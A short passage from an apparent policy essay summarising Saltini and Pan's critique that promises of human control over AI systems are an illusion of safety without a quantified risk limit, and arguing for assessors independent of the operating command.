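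Saltini and Pan make the same criticism of promises of human control, which they call little more than "an illusion of safety" without a numerical limit. They accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable figure unacceptable. In their view, either result would justify the effort by showing how little the promises guarantee. But a government would learn this only if its assessors were free to report that the system had failed, which is one reason to keep them independent of the command that runs it.
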